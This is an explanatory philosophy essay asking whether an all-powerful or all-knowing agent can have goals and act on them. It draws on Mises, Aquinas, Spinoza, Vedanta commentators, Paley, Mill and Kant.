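# Can an All-Knowing or All-Powerful Agent Have Goals and Act on Them?

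## What is a perfect agent, and what is it to act for an end?

In philosophy and theology, a perfect agent is one that is all-powerful, all-knowing, or both. God is the usual example, because most of the literature is about God, but the arguments don't depend on whether any god exists. A number of writers have argued that such an agent could not have goals, or could not act at all, even though greater capability should make an agent better at reaching its goals, and an agent with no limits should be the best. The economist Ludwig von Mises held that only discontented beings act. The philosopher Tomis Kapitan argued in *The Incompatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action* (1994) that an all-knowing being could not be an agent, because nobody intends to do a thing without first feeling that it will take effort and that the outcome is still open.

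Suppose an agent prefers a lake where there is now a desert. An ordinary agent must find water, dig canals, and hope the sand doesn't absorb the water. An all-powerful agent gets the lake simply by choosing it. An all-knowing agent may have no more power than an ordinary one, but it already knows whether the lake will be there. How strange these last two agents are depends on what "all-powerful" and "all-knowing" mean, and philosophers have found both words hard to define.

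### What an all-powerful agent can do

Taken literally, omnipotence is the power to do anything, including making a square circle. René Descartes accepted this, and wrote that God could have made it false that twice four is eight. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence*, almost all philosophers and theologians have rejected his view, which is called voluntarism.

Their main reason is a short derivation. Suppose God has the power to make 2 × 4 = 9. If an agent has the power to do something, then it is possible that the agent does it, so it is possible that God makes 2 × 4 = 9. But necessarily, if God makes 2 × 4 = 9, then 2 × 4 = 9. It follows in standard modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, that 2 × 4 could have been 9. Anyone who wants to keep voluntarism has to reject a step in this derivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence*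 mentions one way to do so, from Earl Conee, who denies that having a power implies that its exercise is possible. This has a serious drawback, since an agent could then have powers that it could not use under any circumstances.

A companion argument excludes necessary truths from what an agent can bring about. An agent brings something about only if it would not have been so had the agent not acted. Cubes have shapes whether or not anyone acts, so nobody, however powerful, brings it about that they do. The two arguments leave only what is contingent, meaning what could be so but could also fail to be so, such as there being a lake in the desert.

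Thomas Aquinas adopted much the same restriction in the thirteenth century, in the article *Whether God is omnipotent?* (Christian Classics Ethereal Library). He saw that the meaning of "God can do everything possible" depends on what "possible" means. If it means possible for God, the definition amounts to saying that God can do what God can do. So Aquinas took it to mean absolutely possible, or free of contradiction in terms. In this sense it is possible that Socrates sits, but not that a man is a donkey. Aquinas did not think that being unable to bring about a contradiction limits God's power, because a contradiction doesn't describe anything that could be done.

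Later writers have defined an omnipotent agent as one that can do whatever it is possible for that agent to do, which is the circular definition Aquinas avoided. Alvin Plantinga's counterexample is a being, now known as McEar, who by nature can do nothing except scratch his ear. McEar would be omnipotent on this definition, because he can do everything that it is possible for him to do. Calling the power "infinite" doesn't help much either, since an agent might be able to move a feather into infinitely many positions and still be unable to move a boulder.

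Omnipotence, then, is the power to bring about any logically possible state of affairs. Specialists narrow this definition further. No agent can now bring it about that a raindrop fell yesterday, though that state of affairs is logically possible. And if a free decision is one that nobody else causes, then no other agent can cause Plato to decide freely to write a dialogue. Much of the technical literature is about these exceptions, but they don't prevent an omnipotent agent from creating a lake in the desert tomorrow.

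Does it really have the lake just by choosing it? James Ross's definition delivers this in the strongest form. For Ross, an agent S is omnipotent when, for every contingent state of affairs *p*, the following holds as a matter of logic:

*p* is the case if and only if S effectively chooses that *p*.

The lake follows from the choice without effort, and bad luck cannot prevent it. Ross's definition also implies that the omnipotent agent has chosen every human decision and that such an agent exists necessarily, consequences that many philosophers dislike. But the example requires only the part of the definition that says the agent gets any possible thing it chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports that part without relying on Ross. It treats power as ability plus opportunity, so an agent would not be omnipotent if circumstances could stop it from using its abilities.

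### What an all-knowing agent knows

The standard definition of omniscience is simpler. An agent is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience and Divine Foreknowledge* notes that much of the literature understands omniscience this way. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so an English sentence and its Latin translation express the same proposition.

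Many writers also require that the agent believe nothing false, which adds almost nothing to the requirement that it know every truth. If the agent falsely believed that the lake will dry up, it would also know that the lake will not dry up, because it knows every truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* treats the definitions with and without this requirement as equivalent, provided that nobody can believe the denial of what they knowingly know.

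Philosophers disagree more about knowledge of the future. If there are truths about what will happen, the standard definition of omniscience includes foreknowledge of them, and so of the agent's own future actions. Richard Swinburne leaves future free actions out of what an omniscient being must know. Peter Geach held that, apart from present trends and tendencies, there is no future to be known. Boethius, in the sixth century, put God outside time, so that God sees everything at once and, strictly speaking, knows nothing *ahead*. Most of these proposals were attempts to protect human freedom, but they also bear on the agent's own choices. If an all-knowing agent need not know whether it will choose the lake, one part of the puzzle disappears, but the agent then knows less than the term "all-knowing" suggests.

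We can also ask whether the agent's knowledge is dispositional or occurrent. Knowledge is occurrent when the thought is before the mind, and dispositional when it is not, as when people know the way to their own kitchen while thinking about something else. Aquinas thought that God sees all things at once and does not work out conclusions from premises. An agent that knows things in this way seems unlikely to deliberate.

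### Attributes an agent could lose

An agent has an attribute essentially if it could not exist without it, and contingently if it could. A king, for example, has his crown contingently, because he could abdicate and still be the same man. Perfect agents can have their perfections in either way. A contingently all-powerful agent could give its power away, but an essentially all-powerful one could not. This is no failure of omnipotence, because its being weak is an impossible state of affairs. (The distinction helps a good deal with the paradox of the stone, which asks whether an all-powerful being could make a stone too heavy for it to lift.) An agent that could lose its omnipotence might still keep it at every moment of its existence, by never doing the one thing that would end it.

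Infallibility is a grade of knowledge between merely happening to know every truth and being essentially omniscient. An infallible agent could not have a false belief, though it might still be ignorant of some things. An essentially omniscient agent is always infallible, but an agent that merely happens to know every truth may be one that could have been wrong. If an infallible agent believes that there will be a lake, that belief by itself guarantees the lake. The best-known modern argument that foreknowledge rules out freedom relies on a guarantee of that strength. The beliefs of an agent that merely happens to know everything do not provide it on their own.

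Theologians usually give God these attributes essentially. J. N. Findlay thought that a being worthy of worship should not have its excellences by accident. There is also an argument that contingent omnipotence is impossible. Two omnipotent agents could not coexist, since one might try to move a feather while the other tried to keep it still, and at least one of them would fail. So if God exists necessarily and is essentially omnipotent, no other agent could be omnipotent. But this assumes the God of traditional theism, and without that assumption the argument does not rule out contingent omnipotence. That possibility is interesting because an agent that could lose its power might want to protect it, whatever else it already has.

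### Ends, means and intentions

An end is a state of affairs or an activity that an agent acts for. A means is something the agent does or uses because it leads to an end. The philosopher Donald Davidson built his account of action from these two ideas. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. His desire for a haircut gives the end, and his belief that he can get one at Gus's explains why he takes going there as the means. Larry may also want cream soda and believe that Gus has some. If that desire plays no part in his going, getting soda is not his end, even if he comes home with a bottle.

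An agent can like and get an outcome, or foresee it, without that outcome being its end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) uses a case from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man paid to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He intentionally poisons the people inside, but he isn't aiming at their deaths. An agent with complete foreknowledge foresees every result of its actions, so to know its ends, one would need to know which of those results it acted for.

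Ends also come in chains. People dig the canal to bring the water, and they bring the water to have the lake. The chain stops at something they want for its own sake.

Philosophers distinguish deliberation, decision, intention and action, which people conflate in everyday talk. Deliberation is weighing options in order to decide what to do. A decision settles what to do. An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, and it guides the agent in doing it. An action is something the agent does, as opposed to something that merely happens to the agent.

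Deliberating, deciding, intending and acting are different things. Suppose a woman sees a friend across the street and waves. She did not weigh any options or plan beforehand, but she waved intentionally and could say why if asked. Now suppose that he owes her money, and she wonders whether to wave or slip into a shop. She is deliberating, but if he turns the corner before she finishes, she never decides. Suppose instead that she decides that she will wave when he looks up. She now has an intention, but if he never looks up, she does not wave. Finally, if a passer-by knocks her elbow and her arm flies up, the movement looks like a wave but is not an action of hers.

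Intention is also more than a strong desire. Michael Bratman argues that a desire does not settle what to do. Someone can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, yet stay at home for years until they intend to go. An action's outward appearance does not make it intentional either. In *Omniprescient Agency*, Hunt (1992) describes taking an umbrella from the stand as he goes out to buy his wife a gift. He takes it intentionally because the act depends on his belief that it is raining, his wish to stay dry and his plans for the afternoon. If the crook of the umbrella had caught in his pocket, he would have left with the same umbrella without taking it intentionally.

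Hunt recalls that Descartes was happy to say that an agent who always saw clearly what was true and good would never deliberate. Such an agent might still decide, or intend without deciding, so an argument that a perfect agent cannot deliberate does not by itself show that it cannot act.

### The want model and the ranking model

Davidson's account includes a desire but leaves open what a desire must be like. Much of the dispute over perfect agents depends on which of two views of desire is right.

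On the want model, to act for an end is to try to fill a felt lack. Mises states this bluntly in *Human Action*, citing Locke and Leibniz. He says that to act, an agent must feel some uneasiness, imagine a more satisfactory state of affairs, and expect that its behaviour can remove or at least relieve the uneasiness. The canal digger fits well enough, since the desert bothers him, he pictures a lake, and he thinks digging will help. If the desert stopped bothering him, he would stop digging. A perfectly contented man, Mises writes, "would simply live free from care." The uneasiness need not be selfish, since other people's troubles can cause it too.

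On the ranking model, to act for an end is to choose an option because it ranks above the alternatives. The agent compares the lake with the desert, ranks the lake higher, and chooses it for that reason. The agent does not have to feel any discomfort. Surprisingly, Mises gives one of the clearest descriptions of this model a few pages later in the same chapter, where he says that man arranges "his wishes and desires into a scale", chooses, and in doing so acts.

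In human life the two models are hard to tell apart, because people tend to feel uneasy about lacking things they rank highly. They give different answers about an agent that has the desert and ranks the lake above it, but is at ease with the desert. On the want model this agent has no motive to act, while on the ranking model its ranking is motive enough. A defender of the want model can reply that ranking the lake above the desert one has is the same thing as being uneasy about the desert. But then "uneasiness" no longer names a feeling, and it becomes unclear what the want model adds to the ranking model besides different wording.

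The ranking model requires at least two options, and the agent must have some basis for ranking one above the other.

If an agent turns a desert into a lake because it wants the lake, must it have lacked something before? If choosing the lake is enough to produce it, is there anything the agent could use as a means? In what sense does the agent choose if one option is plainly the best, or if there is a better lake for every possible lake? And if the agent already knows that the lake will be there, can it still act to bring the lake about? *Two Problems with Knowing the Future* (Hunt, 1997) describes this last worry.

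## Does acting for an end show that the agent lacks something?

The argument from lack starts from the observation that people go after things they don't have. It runs as follows:

1. Whoever acts for an end wants something that is not yet so.
2. Whoever wants something lacks it.
3. A perfect agent lacks nothing.
4. So a perfect agent does not act for ends.

Here, "perfect agent" means an all-powerful one, whether or not it knows everything, because an agent that merely knew everything could still be hungry. Even unlimited power does not quite establish premise 3, since an agent that can have anything may not yet have everything it wants. Some writers respond that the perfect being, by its nature, has never lacked anything. Mises argues instead that an all-powerful being would long ago have removed whatever bothered it.

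Philosophers in Greece, Rome, India and the Netherlands used versions of this argument centuries before Mises did. They more or less agreed on the premises but drew very different conclusions.

### Untroubled gods and a creator without a motive

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, held that a blessed and immortal being has no troubles and makes none for anyone else. He thought that only the weak feel anger or favour. The Roman poet Lucretius turned this into an argument against creation in book V of *On the Nature of Things*. He asked what the gods could gain from human gratitude, and what could have tempted them, after so long at rest, to change how they lived. He thought that only someone annoyed by the old state of things wants a new one, and nothing had annoyed the gods. He concluded that they did not make the world for us and do not run it, though they still enjoy their own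 lives.

Mises's contented man closely resembles these gods, and Mises knew it. In *Human Action*, he describes Epicurean *ataraxia*, or freedom from disturbance, as the perfect contentment that all human activity aims at but never wholly reaches.

The *Brahma Sutra*, a founding text of the Vedanta school of Hindu philosophy, considers the argument as an objection to its own teaching that Brahman, the ultimate reality, created the world. The sutra, 2.1.32, is only a few words long, and commentators supplied the reasoning. In *Brahma Sutra Bhashya of Sri Adi Sanakara*, Sankara has the opponent argue that sensible people don't start even a small job, let alone one as large as making a world, unless it serves some purpose of their own. The opponent reasons that if Brahman had such a purpose, it was not self-sufficient, and if it had none, it did not act. People in a frenzy do act without a motive,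 but the opponent replies that frenzy does not suit an all-knowing being. The opponent concludes that no intelligent being created the world.

A later commentator, Ramanuja, gives a fuller version of the opponent's argument in *Vedanta Sutras*. The opponent grants that the creator has enough power to create the world, but argues that it has no motive, since a motive must be a benefit to oneself or to others. Brahman already has everything it wishes for, so it would gain nothing for itself. Nor could it have acted to benefit others, because a merciful being would have made a happy world, and this one contains old age, death and hell.

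Kumarila, a Mimamsa philosopher who accepted the scriptures but not a creator, made much the same argument in his own name. According to *Jaina Philosophy Historical Outline*, he said that *even a fool* does nothing without a purpose, and asked what purpose an all-powerful and merciful God could have had in making a world so full of pain. Keith's *Karma Mimansa* adds that Kumarila rejected the possible reply that people's merit and demerit govern the conditions they live in, because at the very beginning nobody had any merit or demerit. It also reports that he ridiculed the idea that the creator god Prajapati existed before matter, asking how Prajapati could have felt desire without a body.

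That last question assumes the want model, on which an agent has to feel a desire in order to act on it. Unlike the complaints about misery, the argument from lack would apply even if the creator had made a paradise. The Samkhya school's version, which the introduction to the Jain text *Samayasara* describes, does not rely on misery. It holds that the creator cannot have wanted to help creatures, because there were no creatures yet. Any motive the creator had therefore implies some want in the creator.

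In the appendix to Part I of *Ethics*, Spinoza attacks the popular belief that God arranges nature for the benefit of human beings. He argues that if God acted for an end, God would want something he lacked, and so would be imperfect. Spinoza concludes that God acts without any end, rather than that God is idle or does not exist. His God exists necessarily and acts from the necessity of his nature alone. Everything follows from that nature, much as the properties of a triangle follow from what a triangle is.

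### What Mises concluded

Mises presents his version in "The Limitations on Praxeological Concepts", a section of *Human Action*. (Praxeology is his theory of what follows from the fact that people act for ends.) He argues that a contented being would not act, and that an almighty being would already have removed its discontent. He concludes that "an acting being is discontented and therefore not almighty." He also claims that an almighty being would need no means and could settle everything at one stroke, but these are separate arguments.

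In an earlier essay, reprinted in the Mises Institute's *The Mises Reader Unabridged*, Mises puts the argument briefly, writing "A perfect being would not act." He was so sure because he thought an end, strictly speaking, is always the removal of a dissatisfaction. Getting food counts as an end only in a looser sense, because food removes hunger. If that is what an end is, premises 1 and 2 are true by definition.

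Mises thinks that people devised the concepts of praxeology to understand human life, and that these concepts make no sense anywhere else. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* (Mises Institute edition), he calls it anthropomorphism to ascribe action to God, and adds that human reasoning can never define the essence of omnipotence. On this view, it is a misuse of words to say that God acts, and presumably also to say that God is idle. David Gordon, in an article on Mises and religion for the Mises Institute, points to a passage in which Mises discusses the doctrine that God is "wholly other" than man and says that logic can neither prove nor disprove the core of theology.

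Gene Callahan, an economist in Mises's tradition, reads him the same way. Writing for the Mises Institute, he says that Mises offers no argument against the existence of a supreme being. Such a being may do things simply because it wants to, or it may be playing, but it is not repeatedly using scarce means to get what it desires.

This is a large concession, since a being that does things because it wants to is acting by any ordinary standard. If Mises's "action" covers only the use of scarce means to relieve discontent, an almighty being doesn't act in that sense, but few theologians said that it did. Theologians said that God acts for ends, which Callahan's description allows.

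Mises's system also has an internal difficulty. He insists that doing nothing can be an action: "He who endures what he could change acts no less than he who interferes". An all-powerful agent could change anything, so on this account it acts all the time, even when it leaves things alone and whether or not it is contented.

A correspondent made a similar point to Callahan, that one cannot choose not to act because staying in bed all day is also an action. Callahan answers that people are sometimes conscious without choosing anything. They sit down to work and *find themselves* in a daydream they never decided to begin, and part of the pleasure of a daydream is that nothing in it causes unease.

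That may well be true of people at their desks. It is much harder to believe of an agent that knows everything, at least if it has all its knowledge in mind at once, as Aquinas thought God does. Such an agent is always aware of what it could be doing instead, so its contentment can't be a kind of absent-mindedness. Mises would therefore have to count its leaving things alone as an action.

### Three things "lack" can mean

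The argument from lack works only if "lack" means the same thing in every premise, and the word has at least three relevant meanings. It can mean felt unease, where the agent is uneasy about how things are. It can mean an unmet preference, where the agent prefers a state of affairs that is not yet real, whether or not it feels anything about this. Or it can mean an avoidable shortfall, where things would go worse if the agent did nothing.

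If lacking something means feeling uneasy, premise 3 is quite plausible, because discomfort looks like an imperfection and an all-powerful agent could rid itself of it. But premises 1 and 2 together then amount to the claim that nobody acts for an end unless they feel uneasy. This claim restates the want model, so anyone who prefers the ranking model will reject it.

If lacking something means having an unmet preference, premises 1 and 2 become nearly trivial, and premise 3 becomes doubtful. It seems a perfect agent could have a preference that the world does not meet yet. A conductor who wants the final chord at the end of the symphony isn't missing it during the first movement, since she doesn't want it then. Similarly, if an agent prefers a history in which a desert becomes a lake on Tuesday, then on Monday, when there is no lake, everything is going as the agent prefers.

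The point is even clearer for a God outside time. Broussard, in his doctoral dissertation, describes the view that God has no "before" and "after", and that one eternal act of will settles everything about a thing, including when it comes to exist. If that is right, God never waits for the lake.

If a lack is an avoidable shortfall, premises 1 and 2 mean that whoever acts for an end expects things to go worse if they don't act, which nearly everybody can accept. But premise 3 then has to mean that nothing would go worse if the perfect agent did nothing. Unlimited power doesn't support that claim. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because the more an agent can do, the more may depend on whether it acts.

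So the argument goes through only when "lack" means felt unease, and then only for people who already accept the want model.

### Gordon's objection and the shrinking lake

Gordon had made the point about shortfalls in *Hazlitt For Our Time* (The Mises Review, 2002), a friendly review of Callahan's textbook, *Economics for Real People*. Callahan had written that people who are completely satisfied with how things are now have no motive to act, because any action could only make matters worse. Gordon replied that action requires "discontent with what would be the case if one did not act", not dissatisfaction with the present. He added that Mises had got into theological difficulties by failing to make this distinction.

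For example, suppose an agent already has its lake in the desert, and the present state is worth 10 to it. If nobody acts, the heat will shrink the lake, and that future is worth 6. If the agent acts, the lake will stay as it is, and that future is worth 10.

The future that the agent brings about is no better than the present (10 − 10 = 0), but it is better than the future in which the agent does not act (10 − 6 = 4). The agent therefore has a reason to act although nothing is now amiss. Callahan's sentence is backwards for this case, since inaction would make matters worse.

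Other values show how little the present has to do with it:

| Case | Present | Future without action | Future with action | Gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A desert that a canal would turn into a lake | 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| A lake that lasts by itself | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A desert where rain will soon make a lake anyway | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The shrinking lake | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The gain is calculated without the figure for the present. Mises can account for the first three cases, but the shrinking lake is a problem for him. He also requires the agent to expect its action to help, so he can explain why someone in a desert with rain on the way would not dig.

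### Is foreseeing a shortfall already a kind of unease?

Callahan did not accept the objection, though he wished he had phrased his sentence better. He replies that anticipating future dissatisfaction makes a person uneasy now. The thought that he might be starving next week disturbs him *now*, and he might respond by stockpiling food. All action is like this, he says, because it is always too late to change the present. Even someone who scratches an itch is aiming at the next moment. He thinks it an abuse of language to say that someone is completely comfortable with a future and yet acts to prevent it.

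In terms of the example, Callahan denies that the present can be worth 10. An agent that foresees the 6 is already worried, so its present is worth perhaps 8, and Mises's account then applies as usual. Callahan thinks the same answer covers a supreme being that foresees being unhappy later unless it acts.

This is often true of human beings, who do worry when they see hunger coming. But an agent that is certain it will prevent the shortfall foresees a future worth 10, and it knows that the course of events worth 6 will not happen. It has no premonition of dissatisfaction because there is no dissatisfaction ahead.

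A driver on a familiar road is in nearly the same position. She turns the wheel at each bend because the car would otherwise end up in the ditch. It would be strange to say that the ditch worries her, since she knows she is about to turn the wheel. Callahan might insist that she feels a trace of unease because real drivers do sometimes miss bends, but an all-powerful agent doesn't miss any.

His question about being comfortable with a future has two readings. Being comfortable with the 6 could mean not minding whether it happens, or not worrying about it because it won't happen. An agent that didn't mind would have no motive. The agent in the example isn't worried about the 6, but it does mind, since it ranks the 6 below the 10.

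Callahan has a further answer available, which is that the agent's certainty depends on its unease. Take away all dread of the smaller lake, and the agent would have no motive to prevent it, so it could not be certain that it would. This assumes that only dread can move an agent. Whether that is so is exactly what the want model and the ranking model disagree about, and on the ranking model the agent's preference for 10 over 6 is enough to make it act, and enough to make it certain that it will. (Whether an agent can still *intend* to do what it is already certain of doing is another problem.)

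Mises's argument that an agent who acts is discontented, and therefore not almighty, requires the agent to be actually discontented. He might say instead that the agent would be uneasy if it thought it might fail. Perhaps it would, but if it never thinks so, that doesn't make it uneasy, just as a glass on a shelf isn't broken merely because it would break if it fell.

Mises would probably object to the shrinking lake, because he thought that a state of absolute perfection must be complete and final, and that even the possibility of change was incompatible with it. But this is a claim about perfect circumstances, and the argument was supposed to be about unlimited power. An agent can be able to do anything and still live in a world that needs looking after. It could also make a lake that never shrinks, and then it might have less to do, but making that lake would still be an action.

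### Acting to share a good

The shrinking lake example is less help to a theologian. In the traditional picture, God would be just as well off without a world, so if God does nothing, the future is still worth 10. This brings back the dilemma from the *Brahma Sutra*. If creating a world leaves the figure at 10, God gains nothing and apparently has no reason to create. If it raises the figure to 12, then God without a world was 2 short of what he might have had.

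One possible reply is that an agent can act for the good of others rather than its own. In the *Summa Theologiae* (first part, question 44), Aquinas considers the objection that acting for an end seems to imply needing it, and God needs nothing. He answers that imperfect agents intend to acquire something by what they do, while God intends only to communicate his own perfection, which is his goodness. Creatures gain by coming to resemble him, but he gains nothing. Aquinas concludes that God alone is a perfectly generous giver, because he does not act for his own profit.

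In Question 19, Aquinas says that the will loves and delights in what it has, as well as seeking what it lacks. He adds that things that have some good tend to share it with others as far as they can. For example, a teacher who explains a proof to a student already knows the proof, and still knows it afterwards. She may have other motives, such as her salary, but she is not explaining the proof in order to learn it.

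On this account, God's own good and the good of creatures have separate figures. God's own good is 10 whatever he does. The good of creatures is 0 if there are none and, say, 5 if there are some. Not creating would leave a shortfall of 5, none of it in God's own good. Ramanuja's opponent allowed for a motive of this kind, and rejected it only because of the state of the world. That is a serious objection to the claim that a generous being made *this* world, but it doesn't show that a perfect agent could not act out of generosity.

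Mises holds that even people moved by the troubles of others act to relieve their own uneasiness. Aquinas can be right only if an agent can treat another's good as a reason to act without first being troubled by its absence.

Spinoza knew this defence and rejected it. In the same appendix, he says that theologians distinguish between acting from need and acting to make other things like oneself, but also admit that before creation there was nothing except God for whose sake God could act. Spinoza concludes that God must have acted for his own sake, and must have wanted, and lacked, the things he set about making. Lucretius had asked what harm it would have done us never to have been made. He argued that someone who never existed doesn't miss anything, although a living person has a reason to want to go on living. If he is right, the 0 in the second set of figures doesn't represent a loss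 to anyone.

They are right that nobody would have suffered from the absence of creatures, but it doesn't follow that God suffered from it in their place. An agent might rank a world with happy creatures above one with none. Some philosophers doubt that such a ranking makes sense when the empty world is worse for no one. But if it does, the agent can act on it without lacking anything.

Aquinas's own commitments raise a more awkward problem. He says that God's goodness is complete without creatures, and infers that God does not will them by necessity. But if sharing that goodness is no better than not sharing it, God's ranking of the two gives him no reason to share it. If sharing it is better, it is hard to see how a perfectly good agent could have chosen not to share it. Aquinas keeps God's freedom, so generosity explains how God could have had an end in creating, but not why he created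 rather than not.

### Acting as play

In the podcast episode *Ep. 88 Ludwig von Mises versus God*, the economist Robert Murphy (2019) tries to refute Mises by comparing God to an author. J. K. Rowling is all-powerful over the world of Harry Potter, and nobody infers that she cannot act on it. One listener commented that Rowling writes because she is *not* all-powerful in general. She has to pay for food and shelter, and God does not. Murphy had already dismissed some other differences between Rowling and God as incidental, but this one matters because Mises's argument is about the agent's discontent. A better counterexample would be an author who lacks nothing and writes anyway.

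The *Brahma Sutra* answers its own objection in a similar way. Sutra 2.1.33 describes Brahman's creation as *lila*, sport or play of the kind we see in ordinary life. In *Vedanta Sutras*, Sankara compares it to the recreations of princes who have no unfulfilled desires, and to breathing, which goes on by its own nature without any further purpose. He says that making a world looks like a weighty undertaking to us but is mere play for a being of unlimited power. Ramanuja gives the example of a king who rules the whole earth and plays ball only to amuse himself.

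The two commentators use the same word to make different claims. Ramanuja's king plays for amusement, so he has an end, which is the game itself. Sankara denies that the Lord has any purpose.

Breathing is therefore an awkward comparison for anyone who wants to say that Brahman has ends. People usually do not breathe for a purpose, and it is doubtful that ordinary breathing is an action in the way that waving to a friend is. Sankara defends the claim that Brahman created the world by accepting the conclusion of the argument from lack, that the creator does not act for an end. Some of his commentators went further. They asked why the Lord would not stay at rest instead of creating a world that is useless to him and painful to others, and answered that his conjunction with Maya, the power behind the world of appearances, makes creation unavoidable. This view is close to Spinoza's, on which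 God acts by necessity and for no end.

Ramanuja does hold that the Lord acts for an end, so he faces a different objection. If the king wants amusement because he is bored, he lacks something after all. Sankara saw this difficulty. He admits that close scrutiny might find some subtle motive even in ordinary play, but says the Lord can have no such motive because, according to scripture, he has everything he wishes. This reply will satisfy only those who accept the scripture.

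A better defense of Ramanuja is that an agent can act without any unease to remove. Bored people play to escape boredom, but a pianist may play at the end of a good day simply because she enjoys it. Her evening would have been less good if she had not played, so there was an avoidable shortfall, but she had no unease to remove. Suppose an agent's life is worth 10 to it, partly because it plays, and would be worth 6 if it stopped. It has everything it wishes at every moment *because* it acts. In the argument from lack, an agent must already be content before it acts, which leaves it with nothing to do, but this agent's contentment is partly the result of what it does.

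Mises came close to saying this about human beings. In a passage Callahan quotes, he says that a creative genius "lives in creating and inventing" and is motivated by the act of producing, not by the desire for a result. He concluded that the concept of labour does not fully cover what a genius does. Callahan points out that artists also make ordinary choices, such as whether to write a novel or a short story and what price to ask for it. But a writer who chooses the novel because it would be the better book need not have been discontented either.

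### What happens to the two models

Someone who holds the want model should accept the argument from lack and conclude with Mises that a wholly contented being has no ends. But the shrinking lake also counts against the want model for ordinary agents. The driver at the bend isn't very powerful, and she acts for an end. A defender can broaden "uneasiness" to cover every ranking, but then Mises's conclusion no longer follows, because an agent loses no power by ranking a future it can prevent below one it can bring about.

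The ranking model still holds, on two conditions. What happens must depend on what the agent does, and the agent must rank some possible outcomes above others. Mises is right that a preference alone is not an action. He notes that a man may prefer sunshine to rain and only wish that the clouds would go away. An all-powerful agent can remove the clouds, so it meets the first condition. It could still fail the second if it ranked every possible future equally, because it would then have nothing to act for. Such an agent would be indifferent, which is not the same as being content, and nothing in the definition of omnipotence makes an agent indifferent.

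## Would an all-powerful agent need means, or more than one act?

An agent that lacks nothing can still rank a lake above a desert, and so have something to act for. But if it can have the lake just by choosing it, it seems to need neither a canal nor the many days that people would spend digging one. (The perfect agent here is an all-powerful one, whether or not it also knows everything.)

Mises thought that the whole framework of action does not apply to an all-powerful being. In *Human Action* (Mises Institute text), he writes that "for an almighty being the categories of ends and means do not exist," because such a being could use any means for any purpose, without limit, and could also reach every end without means. A person digging a canal to make a lake has to choose between a spade and a bucket because each is good for some jobs and bad for others. An almighty being could dig the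 canal instantly with a teaspoon, or make the lake without a canal, so it would have no reason to choose between tools.

His reason supports only half of his claim. An agent that gets the lake without using any means was still aiming at the lake, so it still has an end.

### Paley's question and Mill's answer

William Paley, an English clergyman, had raised this difficulty for his own argument in *Natural Theology* (1802), which argues from the structure of living things to a designer. Paley describes the muscle that draws a third eyelid across the eye of the cassowary, a large flightless bird. The muscle has to be longer than the space behind the eye allows, so it bends through a loop in a second muscle, like a rope round a pulley, and the second muscle pulls it further. Paley then asks why God did not simply give the bird sight: "Why resort to contrivance, where power is omnipotent?" He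 admits that people normally resort to contrivance because they lack power.

Paley's answer, one of several he offers, is that God wanted rational creatures to know about him, and that they can see his wisdom only in how he fits means to ends. On this view, God therefore limited his own power and worked within those limits, which Paley suggests may be the general laws of matter, such as inertia and the laws of refraction. It is as if one being had fixed the rules and supplied the materials, and a second being had to be clever enough to make a world out of them.

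John Stuart Mill turned the difficulty into an argument in *Theism*, an essay that appeared in 1874, after his death:

1. To design something is to fit means to an end.
2. Nobody uses means unless the means can do something that the user's direct action cannot.
3. There is nothing that an omnipotent being's direct action cannot do.
4. So a designer who uses means is not omnipotent.

In support of step 2, Mill points out that a man does not use machinery to move his arms unless he is paralysed. He thinks that skill in choosing means is even stronger evidence against omnipotence than the use of means. On his view, an omnipotent being would show no wisdom by choosing a lens for the eye instead of a pebble, because it could have made the pebble work just as well. Mill thinks that nature is probably the work of an intelligent mind, and concludes that this mind has great but limited power and perhaps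 had to work with matter and forces it had not made.

Mill also considers the reply that God used contrivances so that people would recognise his work. He answers that God could have made people know this simply by willing it. If God preferred to leave them in some doubt, he could have given them whatever degree of conviction he liked, short of certainty.

Whether this defeats Paley depends on what God was trying to achieve. If God wanted people to be convinced, Mill is right, and the cassowary's pulley was unnecessary. But God may have wanted people to find out for themselves, by taking eyes apart and seeing how they work. A conviction that God implanted, however strong, would not be a discovery, and people can discover that an eye is well made only if a well-made eye exists.

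Mill also seems wrong to claim that skill requires a difficulty one cannot escape. A poet writing a sonnet could drop the rhyme scheme, but keeping to it takes skill. If God chose to work within the laws of refraction, a good lens could show skill in the same way.

A follower of Aquinas can object more directly that Mill misunderstands omnipotence. Mill describes an omnipotent being as unrestricted by conditions of possibility, but omnipotence covers only what is free of contradiction, and some means cannot serve some ends. If God wants the sun to warm the earth exactly as it does now, under the present laws of physics, he can't put the earth where Jupiter is. And if he wants people to earn their happiness through patience, he can't remove everything that would try their patience. Choosing suitable means in such cases doesn't show weakness.

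Mill can still ask why God would want the present laws of physics, or why God would let trees grow slowly when he could create them fully grown. Thomists answer that God was free to do either, and preferred a world in which things develop gradually through their own natures. This is a good answer only if the growth is worth something in itself. If God wanted only the grown tree, the years of growth are what Mill called an encumbrance.

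### Kant's other kind of mind

Immanuel Kant, in *Critique of Judgment*, questions whether purposes would mean anything to a mind unlike ours. He thought human knowledge requires both concepts, which tell us what sort of thing could exist, and the senses, which show us what does exist. For example, we can have the concept of a blue swan whether or not any exist (Leech 2014, *Making Modal Distinctions*). This is why we need to distinguish the possible from the actual. Kant contrasts our minds with an "intuitive understanding", which would not need the distinction because all its objects would be actual.

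Leech's explanation is that a mind of this kind has no senses, so it can't check whether its thoughts match anything. It can know real things only if thinking of a thing guarantees that the thing exists, either because the thought creates it or because it existed already. Such a mind never thinks of a swan that doesn't exist, so it has no use for the idea of a merely possible swan.

Kant applies the same contrast to purposes. We understand a whole as the result of its parts. An eye puzzles us because its parts seem to be as they are for the sake of the whole, and we can make sense of this only by supposing that an idea of the eye came first and guided its production. This is what Kant means by a purpose. An intuitive understanding would start from the whole and see why the parts had to be as they are, so it would not need to suppose that anybody had arranged them. Kant concludes that purposes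 in nature belong to our way of judging, and that we cannot establish whether an intention lies behind them. If he is right, the eye is not good evidence for Paley's skilful designer or for Mill's limited one.

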